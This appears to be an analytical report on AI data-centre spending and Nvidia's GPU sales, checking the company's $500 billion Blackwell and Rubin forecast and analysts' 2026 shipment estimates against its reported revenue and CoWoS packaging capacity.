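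The cost of the equipment will also reduce profits for years. Kupperman estimated that data centres built in 2025 would depreciate by about $40 billion a year, while AI brought in at most $20 billion of revenue. Revenue has grown since then, but so has the cost. If all four companies divide their spending as Alphabet does, and depreciate servers over six years and buildings over an average of 20, their 2026 purchases alone will add about $92 billion a year to their expenses.

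Critics also worry that chip vendors are paying for their own sales. Jim Chanos, an investor known for predicting the fall of Enron, said in 2025 that Nvidia was putting money into loss-making companies so they would order its chips. Naked Capitalism (2025) reported that he compared Nvidia with Lucent, a telecoms equipment maker that lent heavily to its customers before the dot-com crash. Two months later, Fortune cited a report that OpenAI would take $40 billion from Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon and spend much of it on data centres.

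Vendor money is still too small to explain Nvidia's sales. Even if the whole $40 billion had come from Nvidia and returned to it as orders, it would equal about 37 percent of its data-centre revenue in one quarter of 2026, or less than a tenth of a year's revenue at that rate. The four largest buyers, unlike many of Lucent's customers, have profitable businesses, and over the past year their operations brought in more cash than they spent on capex. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October that "we can fund this plan", and he expects AWS to grow by more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028. In July he said that even $220 billion of spending would not give Amazon enough capacity to meet demand. That is a good answer to critics such as the investor Michael Burry, who, according to Quartz, compares the boom with the dot-com era, when companies built far more than customers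 wanted.

That answer is weaker where the customers are AI developers that depend on investors' money. Some of the demand for Amazon's and Microsoft's computing comes from companies they have helped to fund, and vendors may provide more of the financing in future. The plan to finance more than 20 gigawatts of Broadcom-based computing for OpenAI and Anthropic would require about $700 billion if each gigawatt cost $35 billion, the size of the first tranche. If investors stopped funding such developers, the cloud companies would be left with the chips bought to serve them and would probably order fewer new ones.

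## Nvidia's projection of 20 million GPUs and $500 billion by the end of 2026

On 28 October 2025, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told an audience in Washington that the company had "visibility into half a trillion dollars" of sales of Blackwell and early Rubin chips through 2026. He described these sales as already booked. According to the transcript in *NVIDIA at GTC October*, he also said that Nvidia had shipped 6 million Blackwells so far and that the two generations would total 20 million GPUs. Investors were still arguing at the time about whether spending on this scale could last.

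### What the $500 billion covers

Huang described the period covered by the $500 billion in two incompatible ways. He first called the figure cumulative, which would include the Blackwells Nvidia had already sold. A few sentences later he said Nvidia would bring in half a trillion dollars over the next five quarters, which would exclude past sales.

Three weeks later, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, clarified that the $500 billion was revenue from Blackwell and Rubin between the start of 2025 and the end of calendar 2026, according to FactSet's transcript *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). She agreed with an analyst that Nvidia had already shipped $150 billion of that total and had $350 billion left to ship.

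The total almost certainly includes networking equipment. Kress told the analyst that Nvidia had shipped $50 billion towards it in the latest quarter. Data-centre revenue that quarter was $51.2 billion, including $8.2 billion from networking and about $2 billion from the older Hopper chips:

With networking: $51.2 billion − $2.0 billion = $49.2 billion

Without networking: $51.2 billion − $2.0 billion − $8.2 billion = $41.0 billion

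Only the first result is close to $50 billion. The $150 billion figure is also plausible only if it includes networking, because Nvidia's compute revenue, including Hopper, was only $111.0 billion from February to October 2025.

Even with networking, $150 billion looks too high. Nvidia's entire data-centre revenue in those nine months was $131.4 billion. Epoch AI's estimates of the product mix suggest about $19 billion of this came from Hopper chips, including the H20. Subtracting that and adding perhaps $5 billion for Blackwells sold in January 2025 gives about $117 billion. Nvidia may have calculated the $150 billion from units instead of adding up its sales, since 6 million GPUs are 30 percent of 20 million and $150 billion is 30 percent of $500 billion.

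### Ten million packages

Huang counted dies for Rubin as well as for Blackwell, since he described a Rubin tray as holding four packages, or eight GPUs. The forecast was therefore 10 million packages by the end of 2026, with 3 million already shipped. The 4 million Hoppers he used for comparison need no adjustment.

| Measure | Hopper, whole life | Blackwell and Rubin through 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
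| GPUs as Huang counted them | 4 million | 20 million | 5 times |
| Packages | 4 million | 10 million | 2.5 times |
| Computing power | 4 million H100e | About 27 million H100e | Nearly 7 times |
| Revenue as Huang gave it | $100 billion | $500 billion | 5 times |

The row for computing power assumes 2.7 H100e per package, the figure implied by the GB200s at Colossus. This is probably too low for the later chips. Huang's fivefold increase therefore overstates the growth in the number of chips but understates the growth in their computing power.

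The revenue comparison also depends on which Hopper estimate is used and whether networking is included. Epoch AI's figure for Hopper, about $126 billion, is higher than Huang's and excludes networking. If networking makes up 16 percent of the $500 billion, as it did of data-centre revenue in the autumn of 2025, compute accounts for about $420 billion, or 3.3 times Epoch AI's Hopper figure.

The forecast for Blackwell and Rubin also covers a shorter period, about eight quarters, whereas Hopper was in its thirteenth quarter on the market. To meet the forecast, Nvidia would have to ship about four times as many packages per quarter as it had averaged with Hopper.

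Few readers of the news coverage could have worked out that the 20 million figure counted dies rather than packages. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Dismisses AI Bubble Concerns, Reportedly Projects $500B in GPU Sales* (2025) compared 20 million units of the new generation with 4 million of the old, and CRN reported that Nvidia expected to sell 20 million GPUs. Huang used both counts in one speech, where he also gave the NVL72 rack's 72 packages as 72 GPUs.

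Nvidia seems to have gone back to counting packages as GPUs by August 2026. That month Kress said that a planned 4.25-gigawatt site in Ohio could hold about 1.5 million GPUs, which works out to 2.8 kilowatts each. If she had meant dies, each two-die package would need 5.7 kilowatts, more than three times the figure implied by Huang's estimate, in his speech, of 8,000 to 9,000 racks in a gigawatt data centre.

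### Why Epoch AI counted fewer Blackwells

Epoch AI's revenue model gives 2.54 million Blackwell packages up to October 2025, made up of 1.6 million B200s and 940,000 B300s (the later version, with more memory). That is 460,000 fewer than Nvidia's 3 million.

Rounding could explain just over half of the gap. The smallest number that rounds to 6 million dies is 5.5 million, or 2.75 million packages. But Nvidia would have had to round up, which Epoch AI considers less likely than rounding down.

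The model's prices may also be too high. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia earned $33,000 to $42,000 of compute revenue per B200 and $38,000 to $49,000 per B300. At the central values, the 2.54 million packages it estimates brought in about $100 billion. Spreading that revenue over 3 million packages gives an average of $33,400, barely above the bottom of the range for the cheaper chip. Some buyers did pay less than Epoch AI assumes. It prices every package as part of a system with Nvidia's own CPUs, but Nvidia also sold Blackwells separately, as well as a weaker version, the B100. These would have to be a large share of sales to explain the whole gap, but Epoch AI believes that most Blackwells went into NVL72 racks.

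The model may also assign too much revenue to Hopper, since its Hopper count is 300,000 above Nvidia's. At the model's average price, those chips are worth about $8.7 billion. Moving that revenue to Blackwell would add about 220,000 packages and raise the average price needed to reach 3 million packages to a more believable $36,300. The most likely explanation is a combination of misallocated revenue and slightly high prices. Nvidia knows how many chips it shipped, so 3 million is the better starting point for judging the forecast.

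### Results to October 2026

Nvidia (2025) reported data-centre revenue of $51.2 billion for the quarter that ended two days before Huang's speech. Nvidia (2026) reported $62.3 billion for the next quarter, and revenue kept rising quickly through 2026.

| Quarter | Data-centre revenue | Total revenue | Data-centre revenue since February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to April 2025 | $39.1 billion | $44.1 billion | $39 billion |
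| May to July 2025 | $41.1 billion | $46.7 billion | $80 billion |
| August to October 2025 | $51.2 billion | $57.0 billion | $131 billion |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | $62.3 billion | $68.1 billion | $194 billion |
| February to April 2026 | About $75 billion | $81.6 billion | $269 billion |
| May to July 2026 | $89.0 billion | $96.2 billion | $358 billion |
| August to 25 October 2026 | $107.6 billion | $115.8 billion | $466 billion |
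| To 31 January 2027 (guidance) | About $121 billion, if the usual share | $130 billion | $587 billion |

The last full quarter was the first to include Rubin. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reported that Nvidia began production shipments in August 2026 and that Rubin had brought in $20 billion by late October. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reported that the results were Nvidia's first since Huang stepped down as chief executive. Kress was running the company in the interim.

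Nvidia's guidance of $130 billion is for total revenue, so it should be compared with third-quarter total revenue of $115.8 billion, not the data-centre figure of $107.6 billion. That is an increase of 12 percent, but secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) points out that the fourth quarter has 14 weeks instead of 13. Revenue per week would rise only 4 percent, from $8.9 billion to $9.3 billion, after growth of 20 percent in the third quarter.

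Growth will probably be faster than that, because Nvidia usually beats its guidance. It predicted revenue of $65 billion for the quarter to January 2026 and reported $68.1 billion, and it beat its prediction of $108 billion for the quarter to October 2026 by 7 percent. If it beats the new guidance by 5 to 7 percent, revenue per week will grow 9 to 12 percent.

The guidance also assumes no data-centre compute revenue from China, because of export controls and Chinese policy. This makes little difference to the comparison, since Hopper chips sold to Chinese customers brought in less than 1 percent of data-centre revenue from May to July 2026.

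### How accurate the $500 billion was

The table below excludes the older chips and converts fiscal quarters to calendar years so that the results can be compared with the forecast. The figure for the last weeks of 2026 assumes that Nvidia meets its guidance exactly and that sales are spread evenly over the 98-day quarter, 67 days of which fall in 2026.

| Step | Revenue |
|---|---|
| Data-centre revenue, February 2025 to 25 October 2026 | $466 billion |
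| Less Hopper and other older chips | About $25 billion |
| Plus Blackwell sales in January 2025 | About $5 billion |
| Plus sales from 26 October to 31 December 2026 | About $83 billion |
| Blackwell and Rubin, calendar 2025 and 2026 | About $529 billion |

Nvidia should therefore finish 2026 about 6 percent above the forecast, having passed $500 billion in early or mid-December. The margin could be between 3 and 8 percent, because the deduction for older chips is a rough estimate and the last quarter is not over.

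Readers who took the $500 billion to mean something else would reach a different verdict.

| Reading of the $500 billion | Estimated result | Result ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell and Rubin with networking, 2025 and 2026 | $529 billion | 1.06 |
| The same without networking | $423 to $450 billion | 0.85 to 0.90 |
| With networking, in the five quarters after the speech | $411 billion | 0.82 |

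Only the first reading fits what Kress told investors. On that reading, the forecast was far more accurate than the Financial Times' figures for H100s or Morningstar's for Nvidia's revenue. It was also much easier to make, because Nvidia had the orders and 10 months of the period had already passed. Nvidia's suppliers were at their limits, so it could not have sold much more, and its forecast was largely a production plan.

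Nvidia sold more than it had planned. Kress said in November 2025 that the $500 billion figure would grow, and mentioned new agreements with Saudi Arabia and Anthropic that it did not include. Sales after the speech will come to about $411 billion by the end of 2026, 17 percent more than the $350 billion that she and the analyst agreed was left. Sales before the speech were less than $150 billion, which offsets most of that excess in the cumulative total.

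### How many packages that implies

Nvidia has not updated Huang's count of 6 million dies in its results, so estimates of the number of packages shipped since then depend on the price assumed for each. Epoch AI's price range for the B300 is a reasonable guide for Blackwell. Dividing it by 0.84 to include networking gives data-centre revenue of $45,000 to $58,000 per package, with a central value of about $51,000.

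Rubin's price is much less certain. In FactSet's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Kress puts Nvidia's revenue from a gigawatt of Rubin systems at $40 billion. That is $62,000 to $69,000 per package based on Huang's 8,000 to 9,000 racks per gigawatt, or $113,000 based on the 1.5 million GPUs that Kress gave for the Ohio site. Her figure for the site may refer to later chips that draw more power, and the revenue also covers CPUs and networking.

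If Rubin's share of sales rises to a third in the last weeks of 2026, Rubin will have brought in about $48 billion by the end of the year, and Blackwell will have brought in about $363 billion since the speech.

| Group | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell, to October 2025 | 3.0 million packages | 2.5 to 3.0 million |
| Blackwell, November 2025 to December 2026 | 7.1 million | 6.2 to 8.0 million |
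| Rubin, to December 2026 | 0.7 million | 0.4 to 0.8 million |
| Total | 10.8 million | 9.2 to 11.8 million |

Nvidia has therefore probably reached its 10 million packages, or 20 million dies, but revenue alone is not enough to confirm this, because an average Blackwell price near the top of the range would put the total below 10 million. Nvidia's announced price increases should not affect the estimate, since they take effect only in the quarter that starts in February 2027.

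The same sales correspond to about 17 to 20 gigawatts of data centres. The estimate is a range because Nvidia has given two figures for its revenue per gigawatt of Blackwell. Huang said about $30 billion in November 2025, and Kress said $25 billion nine months later.

### A trillion dollars, then 75 percent growth

On 16 March 2026 Huang raised the projection to "at least" $1 trillion through 2027, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). Nvidia's account of the speech gives the period as 2025 through 2027. An Nvidia brochure says the total covers only Blackwell and Rubin. It compares the total with the $500 billion Nvidia saw "one year ago", though less than five months had passed.

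Nvidia's forecast doubled from $500 billion to at least $1 trillion largely because the new one also covered 2027. Nvidia had sold about $162 billion of Blackwell systems in calendar 2025, so the October forecast left about $338 billion for 2026. If the 2026 amount was unchanged, the new forecast implied sales of at least $500 billion in 2027, at least 48 percent more than in 2026.

Nvidia's later forecasts were more ambitious. In August 2026 Kress expected total revenue to grow about 70 percent in fiscal 2028 (roughly calendar 2027). She said customers' forecasts pointed to faster growth and supply would remain the bottleneck at least until the end of that year. In November the company raised the figure to about 75 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026).

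If Nvidia meets its guidance, its fiscal 2027 revenue will be about $424 billion. Growth of 70 to 75 percent would raise that to between $720 billion and $741 billion the following year. Blackwell and Rubin sales from 2025 through 2027 would then total nearly $1.2 trillion, or perhaps $40 billion less if the March total left out CPUs that Nvidia sells separately. That would make the trillion-dollar forecast 15 to 20 percent too low.

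If Kress is right about the customer mix, about half of the $741 billion would come from the largest cloud companies. Kress cited expectations that the top five will raise their capital expenditure from nearly $800 billion in 2026 to $1.3 trillion in 2027. Nvidia's sales to such companies would be about 27 percent of that spending in both years, so the outlook depends on their budgets growing by more than 60 percent, but not on Nvidia receiving a larger share of them.

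The other half is riskier and comes from businesses, governments and neoclouds, which are smaller companies such as CoreWeave that rent out GPUs. Nvidia helps finance some of these sales. It has invested nearly $50 billion in leading AI laboratories, guarantees some neoclouds a minimum income and is backing one laboratory's credit for almost 2 gigawatts of computing. Kress expected laboratories that rely on Nvidia's balance sheet to account for roughly a quarter of the company's business in the coming year. That would be about $185 billion on the current outlook, so vendor financing matters far more to the forecast for 2027 than it did to sales in 2025.

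Kress acknowledged that critics would call this circular financing. She answered that the laboratories' customers are growing quickly and that Nvidia could redeploy the chips elsewhere if a laboratory failed. Redeployment would work for one failed laboratory while chips are scarce, but it would be much harder if several ran out of money together, because the same event would reduce everyone else's demand for chips.

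### What the supply commitments show

Nvidia has also signed contracts that would make little sense unless it expected sales on this scale. Its commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October. Shilov puts Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion.

Most of the increase between April and July was for memory. Kress said in a statement published by Jon Peddie Research that Nvidia was securing critical components for the next several years. The memory figure in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* equals the entire increase, so it may include other components.

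Nvidia expects a gross margin of 72 to 73 percent in fiscal 2028, which means that goods it sells for $100 would cost it about $27.50. At that margin, the goods behind $741 billion of revenue would cost about $204 billion. The $390 billion in commitments would cover almost two years of such costs, or buy enough components for roughly $1.4 trillion of sales.

Nvidia's purchase commitments are stronger evidence than a speech, because Nvidia will lose money if it is wrong. If revenue stayed at its fiscal 2027 level, Nvidia would need more than three years to use up what it has agreed to buy, and by then it would want different memory for newer chips. Suppliers also have to build factories to meet the orders, which makes higher output in 2027 more likely.

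But the contracts bind only Nvidia and its suppliers, so its customers can still buy less. In 2025, Nvidia had H20 chips to sell in China, but large orders "never materialized", as Kress told investors that November. Part of the extra $111 billion in commitments since July may also reflect higher prices for the same components rather than more chips, since memory prices rose faster in 2026 than Nvidia had expected. Customers also need buildings and electricity before they can use the chips.

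Customer orders are better evidence of future sales. Amazon's cloud business has agreed to deploy another 2 million Nvidia GPUs by July 2028, and OpenAI's existing and planned commitments total about 12 gigawatts. At $40 billion per gigawatt, OpenAI's commitments alone could be worth up to $480 billion, more than all of Nvidia's supply commitments. But OpenAI cannot pay for that out of its own revenue, and Nvidia is working with six investment firms to raise over $500 billion for AI labs in the same position.

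## Analysts' forecasts of Nvidia's unit shipments in 2026

Investment banks and research firms forecast how many GPUs Nvidia will ship in 2026 and how many of those will be Rubins, a breakdown Huang did not give for his 20 million GPUs. Several of these forecasts start from the packaging capacity that TSMC has reserved for Nvidia.

### From CoWoS wafers to GPUs

CoWoS joins a GPU's dies and memory on an interposer, a thin layer of wiring, and one round wafer, 300 millimetres across, holds many interposers. The basic calculation is:

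GPUs packaged = wafers × packages per wafer × packaging yield

Epoch AI estimates how many packages fit on a wafer by adding up the areas of each package's dies and memory stacks and working out how many rectangles of that size fit. Blackwell has two compute dies of roughly 800 square millimetres each and eight memory stacks of 121 square millimetres each. With some space between them, the interposer covers about 2,800 square millimetres, and around 16 fit on a wafer. A Hopper package has only one compute die and fewer memory stacks, so nearly 30 fit. Nvidia's wafer orders therefore grow faster than its GPU count as it moves from Hopper to Blackwell.

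Epoch AI puts the packaging yield, the share of packages that work, at 95 to 99 percent for the older version of CoWoS that Hopper uses, and somewhat lower for Blackwell's version. When packaging fails, TSMC also loses the dies and memory in the package. The packaging itself costs $17,000 a wafer, or about $1,100 per Blackwell, which sells for around $40,000.

Packaging happens six to ten weeks before the finished GPU ships, so some of a year's wafers become the next year's sales.

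In April 2026, the investment bank KeyBanc forecast Nvidia's CoWoS capacity for the year. Zhitong's *KeyBanc* (2026) gives the figure as 650,000 "wafers" in its summary and 650,000 "units" in its text. It must mean wafers, because KeyBanc expected the capacity to support at least 8 million GPUs. The figure also fits other estimates in wafers. It was a 76 percent increase, which implies about 369,000 wafers in 2025, close to Epoch AI's independent estimate that Nvidia used about 377,000 that year. The investment bank UBS put Nvidia's demand for 2026 at 678,000 wafers, according to Zuhair, in *NVIDIA's CoWoS Demand Is Expected to See a Massive Yearly Rise*.

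The calculation below treats every package as a Blackwell, assumes a yield of 93 percent and allows eight weeks between packaging and shipping.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers reserved for 2026 | KeyBanc's forecast | 650,000 |
| Wafers behind the GPUs shipped in 2026 | 44 weeks at the 2026 rate, 8 weeks at the 2025 rate | 607,000 |
| Packages attempted | 607,000 × 16 | 9.7 million |
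| Working packages | 9.7 million × 0.93 | 9.0 million |

KeyBanc's own figures were lower: 5.5 to 6 million Blackwells, 1.5 million Rubins and 1 million Hoppers, or 8 to 8.5 million in all. The bank may have assumed fewer packages per wafer or a lower yield. It may also have allocated some wafers to other Nvidia chips, such as the Vera CPU, which also needs a form of CoWoS. Assuming one more or one fewer package per wafer changes the total by more than 560,000 GPUs, so analysts who agree on the number of wafers can easily differ by half a million GPUs or more.

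### What each forecast counts

| Published | Forecaster | Blackwell in 2026 | Rubin in 2026 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | JPMorgan | 1.8 million | 5.7 million | GPUs, probably packages |
| 6 April 2026 | KeyBanc | 5.5 to 6 million | 1.5 million, cut from 2 million | Packages that CoWoS capacity can support |
| 8 April 2026 | TrendForce | 71 percent, raised from 61 | 22 percent, cut from 29 | Share of high-end GPU shipments |
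| November 2026 | Nomura | Not given | 1.63 million, cut from 2.02 million | Supply of Rubin and Rubin Ultra chips |

JPMorgan also forecast 5.2 million Blackwells for 2025, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA expected to ship 5.2M Blackwell GPUs in 2025* (2025), which took the numbers from a post on X. The article does not specify whether the bank counted dies or packages, but packages are more likely. At about 15 working packages per wafer, 5.2 million packages would take 350,000 of the 377,000 wafers that Nvidia used that year, while 5.2 million dies would take less than half.

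TweakTown also reports that JPMorgan expected no growth in Nvidia's GPU shipments in 2026, even though JPMorgan's figures for the two newest generations rise from 5.2 million to 7.5 million. These are consistent only if JPMorgan's total for 2025 included about 2.3 million older GPUs. That is possible, since Epoch AI's figures suggest that Nvidia had about 2.4 million Hoppers to sell in 2025, although more than half were H20s that export controls blocked or H200s still in stock at the end of the year.

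Nomura's figure of 1.63 million Rubins cannot be a count of packages sold in 2026. At $62,000 to $69,000 of data-centre revenue each, that many packages would bring in $101 to $112 billion. Rubin had brought in $20 billion by late October, so it would need another $81 to $92 billion by the end of the year. Nvidia's guidance implies about $83 billion of data-centre revenue from all its products over the same period. If Nomura counted dies, at two per package, its figure would equal 815,000 packages, just above the range of 400,000 to 800,000 implied by Nvidia's revenue.

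Nomura more likely counted packages that had left TSMC but had not all reached customers. 杨 (2026), in *受零部件缺货影响，野村下调Rubin出货目标19%*, calls the figure chip supply but uses the word shipments for racks. The figure also includes Rubin Ultra, a later version that TrendForce expects to make up a small share of shipments even in 2027. If so, about 900,000 Rubins would be waiting for assembly or delivery at the end of 2026, or roughly two months' supply for the racks that Nomura expects Nvidia to ship in 2027.

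Rack forecasts are less ambiguous. Nomura expects Nvidia to ship 60,000 NVL72 racks in 2026, which hold 4.3 million packages:

60,000 × 72 = 4.32 million

KeyBanc also expected more than 60,000 racks, according to GMT8 Press (2026). These racks would therefore hold about 60 percent of the 7 to 7.5 million Blackwells and Rubins in KeyBanc's forecast. The rest would go into ordinary servers or still be on their way to customers.

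The central estimate from Nvidia's revenue is 7.1 million Blackwells from November 2025 to December 2026, or about 6.2 million excluding the last two months of 2025. Adding 700,000 Rubins gives 6.9 million chips for calendar 2026. JPMorgan's total of 7.5 million was only about 9 percent too high, but it included eight times as many Rubins as Nvidia probably sold and less than a third as many Blackwells. KeyBanc was much closer on both generations, though it made its forecast after a quarter of the year had passed.

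### Why Rubin was late

Rubin needs a new generation of stacked memory, HBM4. Memory makers first have to prove that their stacks work reliably with the GPU. GMT8 Press reported in April that SK Hynix and Micron were behind on this certification. TSMC cannot finish a Rubin without HBM4, because CoWoS attaches the memory and the dies in the same process. KeyBanc cut its Rubin forecast by 25 percent because of the delay.

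By November, memory makers seem to have been struggling more with output than with certification. EconoTimes reported that Nomura blamed weak HBM4 yields, limited CoWoS capacity and the greater cooling needs of Rubin systems. High-bandwidth memory was in shorter supply than packaging even before Rubin arrived. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used 97 percent of the world's supply of high-bandwidth memory in the last quarter of 2025, but only 84 percent of TSMC's CoWoS capacity.

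TrendForce's *Rubin Faces Delay Risks Amid Ongoing Supply Chain Adjustments* (2026) adds three system-level problems. Nvidia was replacing its CX8 network hardware with the newer CX9, Rubin used much more power, and its more advanced liquid cooling still needed work.

Problems of this kind can delay racks even when the GPUs are ready. KeyBanc cut its forecast of Vera Rubin racks from 12,000–14,000 to about 6,000, a much deeper cut than it made for the GPUs. Those racks would hold 432,000 packages, less than a third of the 1.5 million Rubins KeyBanc still expected. A forecast of Rubin chips is therefore a poor guide to how many Rubins customers could use by the end of the year.

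Suppliers were more confident than the analysts. In June they dismissed doubts about Rubin and expected business to pick up from the third quarter (Lee, 2026, *Supply chain dismisses Vera Rubin doubts, sees ramp from 3Q26*). They were right about the timing. In August Nvidia predicted $20 billion of Rubin sales in the quarter to October (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*), and it met that prediction. Vera Rubin supply was still constrained in the fourth quarter, according to Lee and Li (2026) in *Arm-based servers take the lead in 4Q26 growth*.

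### Late deliveries or lost demand?

Customers may wait for the delayed Rubins or buy Blackwells instead, so a lower forecast for Rubin does not necessarily mean that they want fewer GPUs.

In April, TrendForce cut its forecast for growth in Nvidia's high-end GPU shipments in 2026 only from 26.8 percent to about 26 percent, which shows how much substitution it expected. Applying its shares to those growth rates gives the number of GPUs shipped in 2026 for every 100 shipped in 2025.

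| Generation | Earlier forecast for 2026 | April forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell | 77 | 89 |
| Rubin | 37 | 28 |
| Hopper | 13 | 9 |
| Total | 127 | 126 |

Rubin and Hopper lost 13 between them, and Blackwell gained 12. TrendForce therefore expected extra Blackwells to replace nearly all the missing chips. But it cut Hopper because of uncertainty over American and Chinese policy on the H200, and sales that governments block may never happen. Buyers who took Blackwells in place of Rubins also got less computing power per GPU, so the delay reduced computing power more than it reduced unit shipments.

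Nomura expected some of the racks to arrive late. It moved 2,000 racks out of 2026 and raised its forecast for 2027 by 9,000.

| NVL72 racks | Earlier forecast | November forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 62,000 | 60,000 |
| 2027 | 66,000 | 75,000 |
| Both years | 128,000 | 135,000 |

If all 2,000 racks arrive in 2027, the other 7,000 are new demand. 杨 reports that Nomura saw no clear reversal in demand for AI computing.

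Nomura cut 390,000 Rubins from its forecast, enough to fill about 5,400 racks, but lowered its 2026 rack forecast by only 2,000. It must have expected Blackwells to fill some of the other racks, or included chips in the cut that would not have reached a rack before 2027 anyway.

The revisions are good evidence that the delay did little harm to Nvidia's sales in 2026, and the company's results support this. The revisions are weaker evidence about 2027, because a customer can still cancel a late order if its data centre falls behind schedule or its funding runs out.

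### TrendForce's AI server forecasts

TrendForce also forecasts shipments of AI servers from all vendors, including those with custom accelerators. It has published four forecasts for 2026.

| Published | Growth in AI server shipments in 2026 |
|---|---|
| 30 October 2025 | More than 20 percent |
| 20 January 2026 | More than 28 percent |
| 15 April 2026 | About 28 percent |
| 3 August 2026 | Nearly 31 percent |

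TrendForce also lowered its forecast for 2025 slightly, to about 24 percent, in *Strong Demand from CSPs and Sovereign Cloud to Drive Over 20% Growth* (2025). It cited the restrictions on H20 sales to China and small delays to the B300 and GB300. It expected AI server revenue to grow almost 48 percent in 2025 and more than 30 percent in 2026.

Growth in custom chips was a major reason for the higher forecast in January. TrendForce predicted that servers with custom accelerators would make up 27.8 percent of AI server shipments in 2026 and those with GPUs 69.7 percent (*Global AI Server Shipments Forecast to Grow Over 28% YoY in 2026* (2026)). In April it kept its forecast for total growth but lowered the custom share to about 27 percent, because Meta and Amazon needed time to validate and tune their chips (*Extended Component Lead Times Weigh on General Server Growth* (2026)).

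In just over six months, TrendForce more than doubled its forecast of growth in cloud companies' capital expenditure in 2026, while raising its forecast of growth in AI server shipments by about three percentage points. In January it expected the five largest North American cloud companies to increase their capital expenditure by 40 percent. *AI Server Shipments Forecast Raised to Nearly 31% YoY in 2026* (2026) put the increase at about 90 percent for nine companies. The same five account for nearly 90 percent of the nine companies' spending, so the two figures are roughly comparable.

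Some of the extra spending goes on buildings and other equipment, but most of the difference would have to come from more expensive servers. The research firm IDC found large price increases in its count for the second quarter of 2026. Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez (2026), in *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion in the Second Quarter*, report that revenue from GPU servers rose 28.1 percent from a year earlier, although vendors shipped 10.8 percent fewer of them. The average price rose 43.6 percent to about $170,200:

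0.892 × 1.436 = 1.281

Fewer GPU servers could still contain as many GPUs. An eight-GPU H100 server cost around $270,000 in 2023, so an average price of $170,200 means many servers had fewer or cheaper GPUs. If vendors sold fewer of those servers and more flagship systems, server shipments could fall while flagship GPU shipments rose.

IDC's revenue figures are also hard to reconcile with Nvidia's. IDC put GPU server revenue at about $68 billion in the second quarter of 2025 and $87.4 billion a year later. Nvidia's data-centre revenue in its closest fiscal quarters was $41.1 billion and $89.0 billion. Complete servers should cost more than Nvidia's part of them, but IDC's 2026 figure is slightly lower than Nvidia's. The quarters are a month apart and Nvidia's figure includes networking, but these differences probably explain only some of the discrepancy. IDC's report is good evidence that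 GPU servers became more expensive, but not that Nvidia shipped fewer GPUs.

### Is 26 percent growth credible?

TrendForce's forecast of about 26 percent growth in high-end GPU units looks low beside Nvidia's revenue. Data-centre revenue was $194 billion in fiscal 2026 and will be about $393 billion in fiscal 2027 if Nvidia meets its guidance. After adjusting for the extra week in fiscal 2027, that is growth of about 2.0 times. With 26 percent more GPUs, revenue per GPU would have to rise 59 percent:

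2.0 ÷ 1.26 = 1.59

Revenue per GPU can rise because Nvidia sells more networking equipment with each one, because customers choose more expensive models, or because the same model costs more.

Networking can explain only a little of the increase. It made up about 15.5 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue from February to October 2025. If its share had risen to 20 percent, the top of the usual range, compute revenue would have grown by a factor of 1.89 instead of 2.0. TrendForce's *Press Center* (2026) projects that the whole AI networking market will grow from $37.9 billion in 2024 to $279.8 billion in 2027, or 95 percent a year. Nvidia's data-centre revenue grew about as fast in 2026, so a large change in networking's share is unlikely.

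The change in GPU models matters more. Nvidia sold about 3.7 million Blackwell GPUs in calendar 2025, based on its own count to October and its revenue afterwards. Epoch AI estimates that it also sold about 700,000 H100s and H200s combined, and 350,000 H20s. At Epoch AI's central prices, these 4.75 million GPUs would average about $35,700 each.

In 2026 most of the Blackwells were B300s, with a central price estimate of about $43,000. Rubin will bring in about 13 percent of the year's data-centre revenue, but its price is uncertain. Nvidia's revenue per gigawatt suggests about $55,000 without networking, while TrendForce's *NVIDIA's AI Rack Transition Accelerates* (2026) forecasts that Vera Rubin systems will cost roughly twice as much as GB300 systems, which would mean about $86,000 per package. Because Rubin's share of revenue is small, the choice between these prices makes little difference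 to the average price for 2026, which comes to between $44,300 and $46,000, or 24 to 29 percent more than in 2025.

Prices for the same model probably rose less, since Nvidia's announced increases don't start until February 2027. But the 20 percent rise in HBM3e contract prices would add roughly $900 to the cost of a B300 if its memory costs as much per gigabyte as the H200's. Nvidia would have to raise the price by about $3,800, or 9 percent, to keep its gross margin at 75 percent. It may have raised prices by much less, or not at all.

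| Source of revenue growth | Factor |
|---|---|
| Data-centre revenue | 2.0 |
| More networking per GPU | 1.00 to 1.06 |
| More expensive models | 1.24 to 1.29 |
| Higher prices for the same model | 1.00 to 1.09 |
| Left for GPU units | 1.34 to 1.61 |

The last row is 2.0 divided by the three factors above it. Nvidia therefore probably sold 34 to 61 percent more GPUs in 2026 than in 2025, with a middle estimate of about 47 percent. Comparing 6.9 million Blackwells and Rubins, plus perhaps 100,000 Hoppers, with 4.75 million GPUs in 2025 also gives about 47 percent. Both results use Epoch AI's prices, so they are not independent.

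The average GPU would have to cost about $54,000 to $57,000 for shipments to grow by only 26 percent. That is above Epoch AI's whole range for the B300, $38,000 to $49,000, and close to the lower estimate for a Rubin. TrendForce's 26 percent is therefore not credible as growth in the number of GPUs sold, unless Nvidia's average price was much higher than those estimates.

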